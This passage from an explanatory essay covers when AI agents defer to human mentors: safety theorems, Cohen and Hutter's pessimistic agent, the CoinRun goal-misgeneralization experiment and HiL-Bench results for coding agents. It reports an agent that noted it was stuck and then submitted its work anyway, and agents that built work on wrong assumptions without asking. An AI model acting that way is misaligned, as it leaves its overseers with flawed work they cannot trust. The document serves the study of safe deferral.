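Local generalization alone isn't enough. The 2024 paper proves that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets an answer for most sections and has to guess in those.

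The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under that condition, the agent's total added risk and its rate of asking the mentor both approach zero as the number of steps grows. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions change what they face next, with no resets after a bad choice. These agents' average reward approaches the mentor's, and they ask less and less often.

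How often the agent asks depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, the 2025 bound on avoiding catastrophe limits the number of requests over T steps to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that allows requests on about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with 10, and 99.7% with 2,048, the number of features in ResNet-50. These are upper limits, and an agent in a predictable environment might ask much less often. But for inputs as complex as photographs, the theorem guarantees little independence within any realistic period.

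### A distance that has to register the novelty

These results assume much of what the second premise claims, because the agent must be able to compute the distance to its nearest earlier query. Plaut and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an out-of-distribution detector could supply this distance. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues called detecting unfamiliar states "far from trivial", though easier than building a full description of the agent's situation.

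Spots on an X-ray illustrate the difficulty. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk instead jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail for a description that recorded only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

The moth with the metallic patch is a more extreme case. Its activations match those of an ordinary species A, so the distance between the two is zero. Local generalization then requires the mentor's action for species A to be exactly as safe for the new moth. If the new moth is poisonous and A is not, the assumption is false for this encoding, and the guarantee no longer applies. The agent gets no warning of this, because the distance it checks is still zero.

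A designer could keep more dimensions so that fewer differences disappear, but the bound on requests then gets worse.

### Deferring because the worst case is bad

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions. The agent gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns.

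To choose a plan, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models and picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose an agent assigns four models probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, which predicts a disaster. A cautious plan is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold plan. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third and chooses the cautious plan, whose lowest value under the three models is 0.4.

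To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random according to its beliefs, along with one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. Suppose the mentor would earn 0.7 and the agent's cautious plan has a worst-case value of 0.4. If the random amount is 0.2, the agent defers, since 0.7 is more than 0.4 + 0.2. If the random amount is 0.5, it acts. It also defers whenever its best worst-case value is zero.

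This is closer to Chow's comparison than a novelty threshold is, because the agent weighs what it might gain by deferring. The probability of deferring approaches zero over time, and the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

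For any event E, the proof uses a world-model that matches reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so no evidence can rule out one and not the other. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent avoids such plans, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

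β may have to be very close to 1. The bound on the probability of failure is (1 − β) / (c × w), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the ratio of the doomsday model's initial probability to w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the bound at 10% requires a β of 0.999999.

The assumption here is that the class of models contains the true world and a version of it for every event the agent should avoid. An event is defined by the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Some model could treat metallic patches as dangerous if the observations were raw photographs, but if they were the activations of a network that doesn't represent metallic patches, no model could distinguish a history with the new moth from one with an ordinary A. Classes broad enough to make the assumption safe are far too large to compute with, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an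 ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### An agent that didn't represent the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests the whole argument on a real network, from whether an agent detects an unfamiliar input to whether it defers. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In testing, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right.

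The researchers let the agent ask for help at any step and used a second agent, trained on the test levels, as the expert. They first tried five signals based on the agent's scores for its possible actions, including the highest logit and the highest probability. They set every threshold using only the training levels, as the third premise requires.

The agent did better with any of the five signals than with no help, and no signal did significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in an unusual place.

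They then trained an anomaly detector on ordinary levels, using either the raw picture or the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The version that used activations worked better, but it did only about as well as asking at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the five signals based on actions. Random requests at least come early enough to prevent some mistakes.

To see how much better an agent could do, the team trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, one using the picture and the other using only the agent's activations. Both did far better than every other method. The system using the picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system using the activations asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins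 happened to be.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, running right was enough to earn the reward, so nothing favored learning a feature for the coin itself. The evidence is indirect, because a system can ignore information that its input contains. Trying to read the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test. The ledge result also complicates the case for novelty signals, because a system that can practice where the novelty occurs can learn to ask for help at useful moments without detecting what is new.

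A designer usually can't arrange such practice. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, simulate it using only training tasks. They train a deliberately weak copy of the agent, use the full agent as the expert, and choose the policy for asking the expert for help that works best for the pair. The method still requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform on the real test.

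Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of producing an asking policy in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and a robot arm that moves objects on a table. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's reward by a set amount, which ranged from nothing to the average reward per action. At the largest deduction, an agent that always let the expert play would earn about zero. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained on the test tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to the simple kinds of policy the methods considered, not to how the methods chose among those policies.

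### Whether software agents ask

Software agents based on language models can ask questions in words, and many have a tool for this. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested in April 2026 whether agents use this tool when they should. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them changes to large programs and half database queries. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information that the agent needs in each task, which they call blockers.

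Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is to provide statistics on northern California schools, but the schools named are in the south. Many blockers appear only after the agent starts to explore. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about database tasks without inspecting the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

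A language model plays the human. It gives the missing information if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Ask-F1 scores the questions by combining precision, the share that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers they resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

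The pass rates below count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database queries, all information given | Database queries, agent must ask | Programs, all information given | Programs, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
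| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Across both kinds of task, pass rates fell from 75–89% to 4–24%. The drop is this steep partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers would resolve all four only 14% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions and built their work on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more questions about databases, but they were often too broad. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Like the Bielik models with invented names, it had a signal but did not act on it.

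Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 for each question that uncovered a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. Ignoring the final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of uncovering a blocker, which is another form of Chow's rule. After training on 120 tasks, the model had higher precision, recall and pass rates on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved results on programming tasks, and vice versa, so some of what the model learned applied to both domains.

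Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, which includes models from November 2026, the top score is 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% there, compared with about 24% in April, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. But even on the same leaderboard, the top score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. The researchers designed the blockers to be impossible to guess, so a model must ask about most of them to score this high. The April finding that leading agents rarely ask well is out of date for this kind of task.

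HiL-Bench tests missing information, not inputs that an agent can't represent. A model can have features for "quick" and "pit stop" and still need to ask what cutoff to use. It can notice the gap when it tries to write the query and has no number to put in it. An agent whose features omit the coin or the metallic patch never runs into such a gap. High scores on HiL-Bench therefore support the claim that agents can act on a signal, but they don't show that agents would get a signal from inputs they can't represent.

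Other tests of coding agents have the same scope. *ClarEval* (2026) gave eleven agents ambiguous instructions and found that most lacked systematic skill at clarifying them. Its scoring also penalizes redundant questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) sets no limit on questions and lets the agent decide when to stop asking. It checks whether the agent understood the client's requirements separately from whether its software works, to distinguish failures to ask from programming errors.

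### What deferring costs

Each request takes someone's time. Answering the 547 flags per 10,000 inputs in the earlier example, most of them false alarms, would take about 27 hours at three minutes each. A backlog also makes each further request more burdensome. If the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 5, Chow's cut-off for a loss of 100 rises from 1% to 5%.

One reply is to limit how often the agent can defer and reserve deferral for the cases with the highest expected loss. Narasimhan and colleagues build such a limit into their version of the problem. Another reply is to have the agent learn from the answers. The agents in the mentor theorems store each answered situation, so after a false alarm about a half-hidden moth, they recognize similar moths as familiar. A detector with a fixed network and a fixed threshold would keep raising the same alarm.

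People who answer many requests, most of them unnecessary, may also start to approve them without checking. In the version of Chow's rule with a fallible recipient, this raises q, the recipient's error rate. An agent with a 5% chance of error should defer to a human who errs 1% of the time, but not to one whose error rate has risen to 6%. The agent would need to know about this increase, which a designer could measure by mixing in cases with known answers.

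The formal and experimental work leaves this problem out. The mentor in the theorems follows a fixed policy, the expert in CoinRun is a network that is available at every step, and the simulated human in HiL-Bench already has the right answer. In each case the agent defers to an ideal recipient, so the results probably overstate what it would gain from deferring to a real one.

The agent has to do something until someone answers, and stopping isn't always safe. A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 150 meters if its driver takes five seconds to respond, and braking to a halt on a motorway can cause a crash. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which the penalty for rejecting depends on the input. If the penalty for stopping is 1 in a parking lot and 20 on a motorway, and the penalty for a mistake is 100, the car should stop when the probability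 of error is above 1% in the parking lot and above 20% on the motorway.

This helps only if the agent can tell which case it is in. If it can't represent the situation, it may also be unable to tell how much harm stopping would do. Designers can prepare a fallback that is fairly safe in most conditions, such as slowing down and pulling over, for the agent to use while it waits. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation may have no such fallback, which is a reason to arrange, before the operation starts, for someone to be ready to take over.

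The person may also fail to recognize the novelty. A taxonomist can't recognize a cryptic moth species from a photograph any more than the network can, so passing the photograph on doesn't help, though a DNA test would settle the question. The theorems have a similar limit because they compare the agent with its mentor, and an agent that learns to be as safe as a careless mentor is still unsafe. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system without one.

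A mentor can sometimes avoid a danger without recognizing it. Someone who eats only mushrooms from their own garden is safe from a poisonous lookalike in the forest, even if they couldn't identify it. This also protects an agent that lets the person choose what to pick, but not one that brings them a forest mushroom and asks whether it is safe. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter point out that mentors who supervise and step in may fail to notice a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have started it themselves. So it matters when an agent asks for help, as well as whether it asks. An agent that asks late, like the one at the wall in CoinRun, may hand over a situation that its mentor has never had to handle.
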